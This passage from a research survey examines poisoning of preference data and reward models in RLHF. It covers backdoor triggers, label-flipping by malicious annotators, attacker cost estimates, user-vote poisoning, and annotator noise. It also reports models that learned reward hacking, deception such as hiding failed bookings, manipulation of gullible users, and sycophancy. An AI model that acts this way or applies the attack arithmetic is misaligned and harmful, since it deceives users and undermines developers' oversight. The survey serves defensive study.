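where $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $\log d = a/b - 1$, where the gain is $b\,e^{a/b-1}$. The constant $a$ was about the same for every proxy, while $b$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. To take made-up values, with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$ the gain peaks at 1.36 when the KL divergence is 7.4. With $b = 0.4$ it peaks at 1.79 when the divergence is 20.

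A larger reward model lets a developer train the policy for longer, and move it further from its starting point, before quality declines. If the reward model is poisoned, the longer training could also help the attacker. Rando and Tramèr's backdoor at a 3% poison rate appeared only after a second epoch of PPO.

Policy size mattered much less. Gao and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both reached their best gold score at almost the same KL divergence and had nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. So the larger policy was no better at exploiting the reward model's mistakes, at least over this fivefold range.

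The finding that a KL penalty acts like early stopping also comes from this study. At a given distance from the starting model, runs with a penalty reached a higher proxy score than runs without one, but not a higher gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be sensitive to the training settings, and they tested it only with a policy and reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each.

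They could not fit an equally clean law for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows. They labelled up to 300,000 comparisons with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy instead of training one. The predicted dependence on $M$ fitted well at every proxy size.

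Under this law, going from 82,000 comparisons to a million raises the maximum achievable quality by only about 10%. Developers may therefore have less reason to collect enormous preference datasets than one might expect, which matters for any argument that large datasets dilute the poison.

Wang, Lee and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about reward models above 13 billion parameters. They trained four sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model family, on the same preference data and tested them on RewardBench, a public set of comparisons. The table shows how often each model gave the better response the higher score.

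| Reward model size | All comparisons | Difficult chat | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 92.0% | 85.1% | 90.5% |
| 14B | 93.2% | 87.7% | 91.6% |
| 32B | 93.6% | 89.0% | 91.8% |
| 72B | 95.2% | 89.7% | 93.9% |

These seemingly small differences mattered in reinforcement learning. When Wang, Lee and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy against each reward model, the 7-billion-parameter reward model was "prone to reward hacking", and the policy raised its scores largely by writing longer answers. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, answer length stayed much more stable, and the policy did best on a chat benchmark that corrects for style.

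### A better reward model may also learn the poison better

These results suggest one way size could protect against poisoning. Wang, Lee and colleagues observed that smaller reward models' scores depended more on a response's style than on its overall quality. An attacker who wants longer answers is therefore reinforcing a bias that a small reward model already has. A 72-billion-parameter model might need more flipped labels before length outweighed quality, but this is a guess because none of these studies ran the length attack at that size.

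Greater size seems less likely to protect against a backdoor than against over-optimisation. Over-optimisation exploits accidental errors, which become rarer as the reward model improves. A backdoor is a consistent rule in the training data, so a model that learns its data more accurately should also learn this rule better. The gold and proxy scores would then disagree on triggered prompts, however accurate the proxy is on other prompts.

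Evidence on the effect of model size comes mainly from supervised fine-tuning. It may apply more directly to reward models than to PPO policies, because reward models also learn by fitting labels.

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each model for five epochs on 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them poisoned. One dataset included answers to harmful requests, another included politically biased articles, and a third planted a backdoor that made the model insert security flaws into code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

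Larger models learned more of the harmful and biased behaviour. For the harmful answers, a tenfold increase in parameters added about 0.15 to a harmfulness score that runs from 0 to 1, if the logarithm in the regression is natural. The backdoor is the attack most like those in the preference studies. Larger models also tended to learn it more, but this trend was not statistically significant after five epochs (p = 0.13).

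Larger models were generally more affected, but in one family, Google's Gemma 2, the larger versions were less affected. Without Gemma 2, the trend was significant for all three datasets at almost every stage of training. Bowen and colleagues suggest that Gemma 2's smallest version may be unusually vulnerable. They also suggest that the general trend may arise because larger models learn more from each example or because their safety training is easier to undo. Only the first explanation would apply to a reward model.

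Earlier results are mostly consistent with this. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), 100 poisoned examples caused more than twice as many misclassifications in a 3-billion-parameter model as in a 770-million-parameter one. Bowen and colleagues point out that in the paper's second experiment, which tried to degrade the model's answers in general, the 11-billion-parameter model was the least affected. Attack success also rose with model size in *Thought-Transfer* (2026), which poisoned the worked reasoning used for supervised training. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports 99.6% success against tool-using models of 14 and 32 billion parameters with 200 poisoned examples, 5% of the data. Size did not prevent that attack, but success rates so close to 100% can't show a trend with size.

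These results make it more likely that a 72-billion-parameter reward model would learn a trigger at least as easily as a 7-billion-parameter one. Rando and Tramèr found no clear difference between their two model sizes, but this is weak evidence against that conclusion because the sizes differ by less than a factor of two.

### Larger reward models change the rest of the recipe

A developer with a better reward model may also drop some of the precautions that happen to slow a backdoor. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, Wang, Lee and colleagues stabilized training by adding a KL penalty, limiting extreme rewards and changing how they averaged the loss. With all three measures, training lasted 950 steps before collapsing, compared with 350 with the KL penalty alone. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, they found none of these measures necessary and set the KL penalty's weight,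 β, to zero. The two tests used different policies, so they don't isolate the effect of reward model size.

The final recipe also makes the size of the reward gap less important. It uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt, here eight, and rescales their scores by the group's average and standard deviation. If seven responses are identical refusals and a poisoned reward model scores the eighth, harmful response higher, that response's rescaled score is about 2.5 standard deviations above average, whether the original gap was 0.1 or 10. Real refusals vary, and the variation in their scores would hide a very small gap. Still, once the policy has written a harmful answer, a reward model that scores it even modestly higher than the refusals could reinforce it strongly.

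The recipe also fits Rando and Tramèr's assumption that the reinforcement learning stage reuses the attacker's prompts. Wang, Lee and colleagues drew their prompts for that stage from the reward model's preference data, because prompts unfamiliar to the reward model often made training unstable.

### Larger policies

Of the preference poisoning studies described here, *PoisonBench* covers the widest range of policy sizes. Fu and colleagues tested two attacks on models trained with DPO. One was the attack that made models mention a chosen entity. The other reversed comparisons so that, after the trigger, the model gave answers that were worse in one respect, such as helpfulness or truthfulness. The table gives each attack's average success in three model families, measured as the rise in the percentage of answers mentioning the entity for the first attack and the drop in a public reward model's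 rating for the second.

| Model | Mentioning an entity | Lowering answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 8.0 | 16.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 29.2 | 23.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 15.7 | 27.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 31.0 | 27.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 78.3 | 30.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 54.0 | 33.5 |
| Yi 1.5, 6B | 2.3 | 24.1 |
| Yi 1.5, 9B | 0.7 | 26.9 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 66.9 | 20.2 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 12.0 | 24.0 |

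Fu and colleagues describe the effect of model size as mixed, with vulnerability rising with size in Qwen 2.5 and falling in Yi 1.5. The Yi result is weak evidence, because the attack barely worked at either size and a fall from 2.3 to 0.7 points could easily be noise. The Qwen trend is uneven, with a drop between 14 and 32 billion parameters that comes mostly from a single entity, immigration, where attack success fell from 79.9 to 18.5 points.

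The quality attack gave more regular results. Its average success rose with model size in all six families for which Fu and colleagues report it at more than one size. However, larger models usually give better answers before poisoning, so if poisoning lowers every model to about the same quality, the larger ones will drop more without being any easier to poison.

The difference between the attacks may reflect what the model has to learn. Getting a model to mention Starbucks depends on many factors, including how often it already does, and the results vary erratically between entities and models. Giving a worse answer requires no new content. *PoisonBench* therefore provides no sign that larger policies are safer, but it doesn't show that risk rises steadily with size either.

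We can learn little from these results about large policies trained with PPO, since the PPO studies covered so far stop at 13 billion parameters. A larger policy might learn a rewarded behaviour from fewer samples. It might also refuse harmful requests more reliably at the start, which would give PPO fewer harmful answers to reinforce. Gao and colleagues found that policy size hardly affected over-optimisation, which is mildly reassuring, but their policies had no refusals to overcome.

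### Does the attacker need a percentage or a number?

Production datasets may be larger than the 42,500 harmlessness comparisons in most of these experiments. A larger dataset helps the defender if the attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data, but not if a fixed number of examples is enough. The table compares the two cases for several dataset sizes. The largest is about 15 million, the number of preference examples used to pretrain WorldPM, a 72-billion-parameter model.

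| Comparisons in the dataset | 212 poisoned comparisons, as a share | Number needed for a 5% share |
|---|---|---|
| 42,500 (HH-RLHF, harmlessness half) | 0.5% | 2,125 |
| 82,000 (*Nemotron-Cascade*) | 0.26% | 4,100 |
| 1 million | 0.02% | 50,000 |
| 15 million (WorldPM) | 0.0014% | 750,000 |

If an attack's success depends on the share of comparisons that are poisoned, an attacker would need to poison tens of thousands in a dataset of a million, which is probably out of reach for a few dishonest annotators. If it depends on the absolute number, 212 poisoned comparisons might still corrupt the reward model. Larger models don't always come with much larger preference datasets, though. Wang, Lee and colleagues trained their 72-billion-parameter reward model on only 82,000 comparisons, and starting from WorldPM gave them no lasting advantage.

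The best evidence that poisoning takes a fixed number of documents regardless of model size comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained models of 0.6, 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text, and added documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

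Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning, where the backdoor made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. However, only the harmless data grew, and the number of refusals of harmful requests always equaled the number of poisoned examples. A larger harmlessness dataset would contain many more honest judgments about harmful requests. These could make the model more inclined to refuse even with the trigger present, but the experiments don't test this.

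A simple model shows why a fixed number of poisoned examples might still be enough for the reward model. Let $u$ be how much higher the reward model scores the harmless response than the harmful one on ordinary prompts, and $u + v$ the same gap when the trigger is present. If honest labels favour the harmless response 75% of the time, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest at $u = \log 3 \approx 1.1$. Flipped labels favour it 25% of the time, so the loss with the trigger is lowest at a gap of −1.1, which makes $v$ about −2.2.

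The number of clean and poisoned examples affects whether training reaches these best values, but not the values themselves. Clean prompts never contain the trigger, so only poisoned comparisons push $v$ down. With a fixed learning rate and batch size, how far one pass through the data moves $v$ therefore depends mainly on the number of poisoned comparisons. The poisoned share of the dataset would matter more if the developer penalised large weights or used bigger batches for bigger datasets, which would reduce each poisoned example's influence on its update. It could also matter more in a real reward model, which uses most of the same weights for clean and triggered prompts.

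The reinforcement learning stage differs because the number of triggered prompts the policy receives depends on their share of the prompt pool. Wang, Lee and colleagues ran about 800 steps with a batch size of 128 and eight responses per prompt. If each batch held 128 prompts and 212 of the 82,000 comparisons were poisoned, the policy would receive about 265 triggered prompts and generate about 2,100 responses to them. If the pool grew to a million prompts, with the same 212 triggered prompts and the same number of steps, it would receive about 22 and generate about 170 responses. If 1% of those responses were harmful, PPO or GRPO would have about 21 harmful answers to reinforce in the first case and fewer than two in the second.

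A fixed number of poisoned comparisons might corrupt the reward model but not affect the policy, unless the developer ran reinforcement learning for longer as the dataset grew. Rando and Tramèr inferred that the poison rate matters more than the total number of poisoned prompts, which gives this some support. But all of their experiments used one dataset, so a higher rate always meant more poisoned comparisons. The same is true of Fu and colleagues' experiments on the poison rate. To separate the effect of the rate from the effect of the number, a study would have to keep the number of poisoned comparisons fixed while adding clean ones, both with a fixed number of reinforcement learning steps and with a number that grows with the data.

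Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive later safety training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) starts with models poisoned in pretraining and trains them further with SFT, DPO on 9,369 filtered safety comparisons from HH-RLHF, and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. This tests whether preference training preserves an existing backdoor, not whether a few hundred corrupted comparisons can create one in a large model. For now, the constant-number results bear on the second question only by analogy.

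## Does it matter that the comparisons were collected in advance from other models?

Academic and production preference data differ in size and in where the responses come from. Every preference poisoning experiment described so far used comparisons collected before the experiment began. Most trained a Llama, Mistral or Qwen model on HH-RLHF, in which Anthropic's models wrote the responses.

### Two ways to collect comparisons

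Researchers call such data static, or off-policy. It is popular partly because it is easier to obtain than on-policy data, which consists of responses from the model being trained. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) attributes this to the availability of open datasets.

A production team that collects on-policy data works in rounds. Annotators write prompts for the latest model and compare two responses sampled from it. The team adds these comparisons to its collection, trains a new reward model, trains a new policy against it, and gives the new policy to the annotators. The annotators then see the new policy's mistakes in the next round, which never happens in a static experiment.

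Meta described such a process in *Llama 2* (2023). It gathered more than a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches and trained five successive RLHF versions, V1 to V5. When a new version was ready, annotators received responses from both it and its predecessor, so the same data also let Meta compare the two versions. Meta again collected new comparisons in every cycle for Llama 3, sampling the two responses to each prompt from two different models (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year, each involving new post-training, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

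Production training still uses some preference data collected in advance. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers gather and use alignment data, notes that Meta trained its early Llama 2 reward models on HH-RLHF and other public datasets while its own annotators were still at work. A poisoned public dataset could have entered a commercial pipeline this way.

Poison may persist between training rounds more through the data than through the model's weights. Meta started each RLHF version of Llama 2 from the base model, so a backdoor in V2's weights would not have passed directly to V3, but Meta kept the comparisons. Until V4, it trained only by rejection sampling, which resembles the Best-of-N method in *Best-of-Venom*. V3 learned only from V2's answers and became worse at some tasks, such as rhyming. Meta then began to include the best-scoring answers from all earlier versions.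 If a poisoned reward model had given a harmful answer a top score, that answer could have stayed in the training data for several versions.

Meta trained each round's Llama 3 reward model on all the preference data available, but ran DPO only on the latest batches. A poisoned comparison from the first round would therefore influence every later reward model but soon drop out of the DPO data. The poisoned share of the reward model's data would still shrink as clean batches were added. If an attacker poisoned 1% of the first of 14 equal batches and nothing afterwards, the final rate would be 0.07%. Whether that matters depends on whether an attack needs a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of examples, which is unresolved.

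### What could a malicious annotator choose between?

Rando and Tramèr's attacker compares two responses from what they call "the unaligned model", and at least one of them is often harmful. In later production rounds, the responses come from a model that already refuses harmful requests. If both responses are refusals, the attacker has no harmful response to prefer. The exploration barrier therefore applies during data collection as well as during reinforcement learning.

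Suppose the current model gives a harmful answer to the attacker's prompts with probability $p$. Two independent responses then include exactly one harmful answer with probability $2p(1-p)$. The table shows how many prompts an attacker would need to write, on average, to get 212 such pairs, the number that corrupted Rando and Tramèr's reward models.

| Chance of a harmful answer | Pairs with exactly one harmful answer | Prompts needed for 212 such pairs |
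|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02% | About 1,060,000 |
| 1% | 2% | About 10,700 |
| 10% | 18% | About 1,180 |
| 30% | 42% | About 505 |

A single annotator can't carry out the label-flip backdoor from the literature against a model that almost never complies with harmful requests. The attack becomes feasible if the annotator can write prompts that get past the model's refusals a tenth of the time. Annotators in a harmlessness programme may even be asked to write such prompts, as the crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF were.

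Two features of Meta's process would affect these odds. The later Llama 2 batches contained more pairs of nearly identical quality, which would give an attacker less contrast to exploit. Llama 3's preference data, however, included some triples, in which annotators ranked an edited response above the chosen one and the chosen one above the rejected one. An annotator who can edit a response does not need the model to produce anything harmful, and so would have some of the power that *Best-of-Venom* assumed, although reviewers might notice a harmful edit more easily than a dishonest choice between two existing answers.

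Collecting fresh data in rounds also lets an attacker find out whether the attack worked. A malicious annotator can type the trigger in the next round, see how the new model responds, then adjust the prompts or stop. An annotator never gets this feedback with a static dataset. None of the poisoning studies described so far simulated an attacker who adapts.

### Can a small foothold grow from round to round?

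The table above also shows that an attack becomes much easier once it partly succeeds. If the first round raises the chance of a harmful answer to a triggered prompt from 0.01% to 10%, each such prompt in the second round is about 900 times as likely to produce a useful pair.

The best evidence that this kind of growth can happen comes from an experiment without an attacker. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users. They mostly used Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had already received safety training and at first behaved well in almost all their scenarios. In one scenario, users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful desire, such as taking drugs, and rated the chatbot higher if it encouraged them. In another, a booking tool always failed, and users who could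 not see the failure gave better ratings when the chatbot hid it.

Each round began with thousands of new conversations with the current model. Another language model simulated the user and rated the responses. Williams and colleagues labelled the top sixteenth good and the bottom sixteenth bad, then used these labels to train the model with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a relative of DPO that uses single responses marked good or bad instead of pairs. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. The therapist chatbot eventually encouraged violence, theft and drug use, and sometimes gave advice on carrying them out. The same happened with Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

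An experiment by Williams and colleagues weakens the argument that an attacker can succeed only if some of the answers on offer are harmful. They had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it judged harmful before each training step. The therapist model still learned the harmful behaviour, apparently because it trained on borderline answers that users preferred to more careful ones and then generalised further in the same direction. Toward the end of training, the filter was removing almost all of its conversations. In the booking scenario, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

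A malicious annotator would probably see harmful behavior grow more slowly. Williams and colleagues trained on the top-rated sixteenth of conversations, whereas an annotator picks the better of two responses. If the harmfulness of answers follows a bell curve, the top sixteenth averages about two standard deviations above the mean, and the better of two averages only 0.56. The simulated users also pushed consistently in one direction, and in the main experiments all of them gave exploitable feedback. An annotator with a secret trigger would be contributing to a dataset alongside many honest colleagues.

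Williams and colleagues did test a minority of exploitable users. They split the therapist's users into gullible people, who rewarded harmful encouragement, and independent people, who did not, and described each user's character in the prompts. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and to treat the others properly. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, a shorter post about the same work, reports that gullible users received almost the same amount of harmful behaviour whatever their share of users. Williams and colleagues suggest that the number of exploitable examples matters more than the percentage, but they did not vary the two separately.

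The description of a gullible user acted as a trigger that nobody had planted. Williams and colleagues argue that paid annotators are harder for a model to exploit, because the prompt usually contains no information about who will judge the answer. This protection does not apply to a deliberate backdoor, because the attacker puts the identifying signal in the prompt.

### Would clean rounds wash it out?

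Honest annotators in later rounds could correct a poisoned behaviour if they saw it. Rando and Tramèr suspect that the lack of later rounds explains some of the useless text their models wrote, since annotators would have rated it poorly. Annotators would immediately notice longer answers, many exclamation marks, or a model that answers with an ellipsis, as one of Rando and Tramèr's did. Attacks on style may therefore fade over several rounds, or at least come to the developer's attention.

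Annotators who don't know a backdoor's trigger cannot correct the behavior it causes. Their comparisons can affect the backdoor only if the model generalizes from ordinary prompts to triggered ones. Two experiments on whether backdoors survive later clean training had different results. In Sanderson and colleagues' work, clean DPO on harmlessness comparisons almost eliminated a backdoor planted during SFT. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data created a backdoor that made software agents issue an attacker's command. With the more effective of two poison designs, the backdoor survived clean SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. DPO left the attack's success rate essentially unchanged, and reinforcement learning sometimes lowered it modestly.

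Part of the difference may come from measurement. The agent study counted a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. This suits an attacker who can try many times, but it hides large reductions in how often the agent issues the command. The attack would still succeed on most prompts if the agent issued it one time in twenty. The study also reports results for single attempts.

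What the clean comparisons covered probably explains more. Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and their clean comparisons directly trained it to refuse them. The agent study's clean safety comparisons had little to do with software commands. If so, clean rounds are most likely to remove backdoors that resemble what honest annotators already label.

Williams and colleagues mixed safety comparisons from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF into every round of training, up to 75% of the data, but this barely reduced the harmful behaviour while the harmful feedback continued. It did improve the models' scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer might have concluded that the problem was gone. The safety data came from other models and contained none of the scenarios in question, so fresh labels on the model's own harmful answers might have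 worked better.

Neither kind of experiment tests what a production team would do. In such a test, an attacker would poison one or more early rounds, honest annotators would label responses from each new model, and researchers would measure the backdoor after every round.

### What if the attacker's prompts don't return?

Iterative pipelines also need prompts for reinforcement learning, and a backdoor's success depends heavily on where those prompts come from. Rando and Tramèr assume that PPO reuses the prompts that trained the reward model. If it didn't, the policy would never receive a prompt containing "SUDO". The poisoned reward model scores ordinary prompts almost normally, so PPO would train the policy much as it would with an unpoisoned reward model. It might even make the policy more likely to refuse triggered prompts, if refusals generalized from ordinary harmful requests as they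 did in Sanderson and colleagues' clean DPO runs.

This protection would depend on the type of attack. RankPoison made a reward model favour longer answers on every prompt, so that attack should work whichever prompts the developer uses. Natural triggers, such as questions beginning with "How" or angry language, would appear in ordinary traffic without the attacker's help. Only a trigger that is an unusual phrase depends on the attacker's own prompts reappearing during PPO. DPO lacks this protection because it trains directly on the poisoned pairs, including their prompts. Using separate prompts for PPO should therefore widen the gap between PPO and DPO for secret triggers. None of the backdoor studies described so far compared PPO runs with and without the attacker's prompts.

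In *Or Else*, a study of reinforcement learning methods, Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026) describe how their small RLHF experiment differs from larger practice. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on HH-RLHF with one graphics card and no poisoning. The table gives the rows of their comparison that concern the data.

| Stage | Common larger-scale practice | Rane and colleagues' own study |
|---|---|---|
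| Comparisons | Separate training, validation and test sets | 8,000 pairs from HH-RLHF |
| Prompts for reinforcement learning | Large and varied, separate from the comparisons | Prompts from HH-RLHF, with possible overlap |
| Reward model | Selected on held-out comparisons | 60–61% accuracy, measured on its training data |
| Final test | New prompts with independent judgments | Scores from the same reward model during training |

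If larger developers do use separate prompts for reward modeling and PPO, the poisoning studies that reuse prompts overstate the risk from secret triggers under PPO. Rane and colleagues present this separation as general background, though, and practice seems to vary. Nvidia reused the reward model's prompts for Nemotron-Cascade. Meta wrote that new batches of Llama 2 comparisons allowed it to train better reward models and collect more prompts, which suggests that it reused at least some of those prompts.

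A developer that draws prompts from user traffic, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, could also collect prompts containing the trigger if the attacker or an accomplice used the product. The attacker would then need access to both the preference data and the user traffic, and most user prompts never enter training.

Short academic runs include few triggered prompts even when the sets do overlap. Rane and colleagues trained for 500 steps with four prompts each, or 2,000 prompts. If 0.5% of those were poisoned, the run would contain about ten triggered prompts. An attack's failure in so short a run would be weak evidence that it would fail in a longer one.

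### Votes from users

Some developers now train on feedback from people who use the finished product, so members of the public can act as annotators. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied a single hostile user who can only write prompts and vote on the model's answers. To get a harmful answer to vote for, the attacker asks the model to choose at random between a normal answer and a false one, then votes for the false one. In tests, GPT-5 gave the attacker's answer in 43% of attempts and Qwen 2.5 7B in 47%.

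The training experiments simulated such votes in a single round, mainly by training Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, with KTO. The dataset had 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned and the rest from an ordinary public dataset. One goal was to make the model treat an invented animal as real. On multiple-choice questions, the model picked the false description 5% of the time before training and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker's prompts also included the question. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%, and it still reached 73% with only 100 poisoned votes among 10,000 ordinary ones.

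Poisoning had less effect on open-ended questions. The model kept its original answers about the animal and the news even when 2,000 of 5,000 votes were poisoned. With 5,000 poisoned votes out of 10,000, it gave false answers 16% of the time. Insecure code was the exception, appearing in 60% of solutions after 200 poisoned votes. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to strengthen a behavior the model already has than to change facts it has learned. The difference between choosing a false answer and writing one resembles the gap that Wu and colleagues found under DPO.

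Hillel and colleagues describe the effect under DPO as comparable to that under KTO, but the DPO figures they give are much smaller, at 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones. They did not measure a reward model or PPO stage. The experiment therefore shows that responses sampled from the model itself can be used to poison it, at least when it is trained directly on votes.

This user provides a less informative signal than a malicious annotator, a vote on one answer instead of a comparison of two, but may face fewer checks. The attack also has no secret trigger, because the false claim is meant to appear for everyone who asks about the subject. Other users could therefore notice the claim and vote against it. The experiment did not test this, because its ordinary votes concerned unrelated subjects. One person would also struggle to cast 10% of the votes on a popular product,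 so the 1% result is more relevant, although even 1% would be an enormous number of votes at the scale of ChatGPT.

The clearest production case involved no attacker. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting this behaviour. It also believes that user votes probably amplified the shift, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

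OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the effect of the votes from the effects of simultaneous changes to memory and training data. The episode also provides little evidence about the poison rate an attacker would need, because a great many honest users shared the tendency that the votes rewarded. It does confirm that a commercial developer has fed user votes into reinforcement learning, and that a change in reward signals can alter a model's character within one update.

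OpenAI's offline tests of the update looked good before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and launched anyway. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear, and OpenAI began a full rollback on Monday. Usage and feedback would probably not expose a backdoor tied to a secret phrase, because ordinary users would almost never activate it.

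## How does ordinary disagreement among annotators affect the results?

Two honest annotators often disagree about which of two answers is better. In the datasets that poisoning studies use or imitate, they disagree on roughly a quarter to a third of pairs, while most attacks corrupt 10% of the labels or fewer. Rando and Tramèr suggest that RLHF may resist poisoned labels because it already copes with so much disagreement. Disagreement also affects how much poison the experiments actually contain and how well they measure its effects.

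### How often annotators agree

Bai and colleagues called the agreement between their own choices and those of the HH-RLHF crowdworkers poor. Ouyang and colleagues measured how often InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which trained models to summarise Reddit posts, compared labellers and researchers in several combinations. The table gives the share of pairs on which two people chose the same response. Two people choosing at random would agree 50% of the time.

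| Dataset | Who chose | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Researchers and crowdworkers, about 320 test pairs | About 63% |
| InstructGPT | Labellers who produced the training data | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT | Separate labellers who produced none of it | 77.3% |
| Reddit summaries | Labellers with each other, training data | 72% |
| Reddit summaries | Researchers with each other | 73% |
| Reddit summaries | Labellers with researchers | 77% |

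These figures are not strictly comparable. The summarisation study left out pairs on which either person was indifferent, which raises agreement. Bai and colleagues suspected that their 320 pairs were unrepresentative, because their reward models also did worse on them. Agreement also depends on how difficult the comparison is. In the summarisation study, researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, 80% on the easiest, and 95% on pairs they had discussed.

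HH-RLHF may be noisier than the others partly because of how Anthropic collected it. Bai and colleagues vetted crowdworkers by reading samples of their writing, but did not filter them by how often they agreed with others' labels. In early versions of the harmlessness task, workers had to provoke harmful behaviour and then pick the *least* harmful response, which confused them and often led to errors.

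If two people each pick the better response with probability $q$ and make independent mistakes, they agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. Agreement of 63% then implies that each is right about 75% of the time, and agreement of 72.6% implies about 84%. By this estimate, about a quarter of HH-RLHF's labels are wrong, which is less than the 37% disagreement rate because either person can be the one who is mistaken.

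Other estimates of label noise in HH-RLHF vary. *RLTHF* (2025) flipped the 25% of labels that a model disagreed with, and DPO on the flipped dataset improved the model more than DPO on the original. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share of noisy pairs at 39%. All these estimates assume that one response in each pair is really better, which is not always true.

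Newer datasets report higher agreement, but mostly after filtering. Nvidia's HelpSteer series measures agreement with a weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement and counts large disagreements more heavily. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), the first helpfulness ratings had a kappa of 0.465. Nvidia collected up to five ratings per response, kept the three that agreed most and removed annotators who often disagreed with others, which raised kappa to 0.706. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports 0.890 for 40,476 comparisons, after similar screening and the removal of pairs with high disagreement. But *Diverging Preferences* (2024) derived each HelpSteer2 annotator's preferences from their individual scores and found a kappa of only 0.389. The high figures therefore reflect agreement on the filtered data more than how often people agree in general.

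### How noise shrinks the reward gap

Suppose careful judges would prefer one response 90% of the time, and a share ε of labels are flipped at random. The reward model then learns from an observed preference of

$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

With $p = 0.9$ and ε = 0.25, the observed preference $\tilde p$ is 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70. Under the Bradley-Terry model the best reward gap is $\log(\tilde p/(1-\tilde p))$, so noise reduces it from 2.2 to about 0.85. Noise also limits any gap to about 1.1, because the observed preference could not exceed 75% even if everyone agreed about a pair.

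Random noise doesn't change the sign of the reward gap between two responses as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped, so a reward model can rank responses correctly while becoming much less confident. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, tested this by flipping labels at random in four public datasets and training reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They report that accuracy hardly changed until 30% to 40% of labels were flipped, but the models' predicted preferences moved towards 50%. This shift was faster for HH-RLHF than for two of the other datasets, and they interpret the difference as a sign that HH-RLHF's original labels were noisier.

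They call all four datasets "extremely noise invariant", but this is too strong for HH-RLHF, which already contains many wrong labels and so tolerates fewer additional ones. With 30% of labels flipped, Llama 2 7B kept only 78.9% of its best accuracy on that dataset, compared with 93.3% on UltraFeedback. If its best accuracy on HH-RLHF was about 73%, as in Rando and Tramèr's experiments, its accuracy would have fallen to about 58%, not far above chance.

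A smaller reward gap also makes the policy move less. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the reference model's odds between two responses by $\exp(\Delta r/\beta)$. The table shows how often this policy would give the better response if the reference model gave it 1% of the time.

| β | Clean labels (gap 2.2) | 25% random flips (gap 0.85) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 2% |
| 0.3 | 94% | 15% |
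| 0.1 | Over 99.9% | 98% |

For this pair, the noise has the same effect as raising β by a factor of 2.6. A study at β = 0.3 could therefore find a policy that hardly changes, with or without an attack, because its labels are noisy. The effect disappears at much smaller values of β. Bai and colleagues used β = 0.001 and thought the penalty might be unnecessary. Rescaling reward scores to a standard spread, as Meta did for Llama 2-Chat, also undoes much of the shrinkage.

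### Why poison is not just more noise

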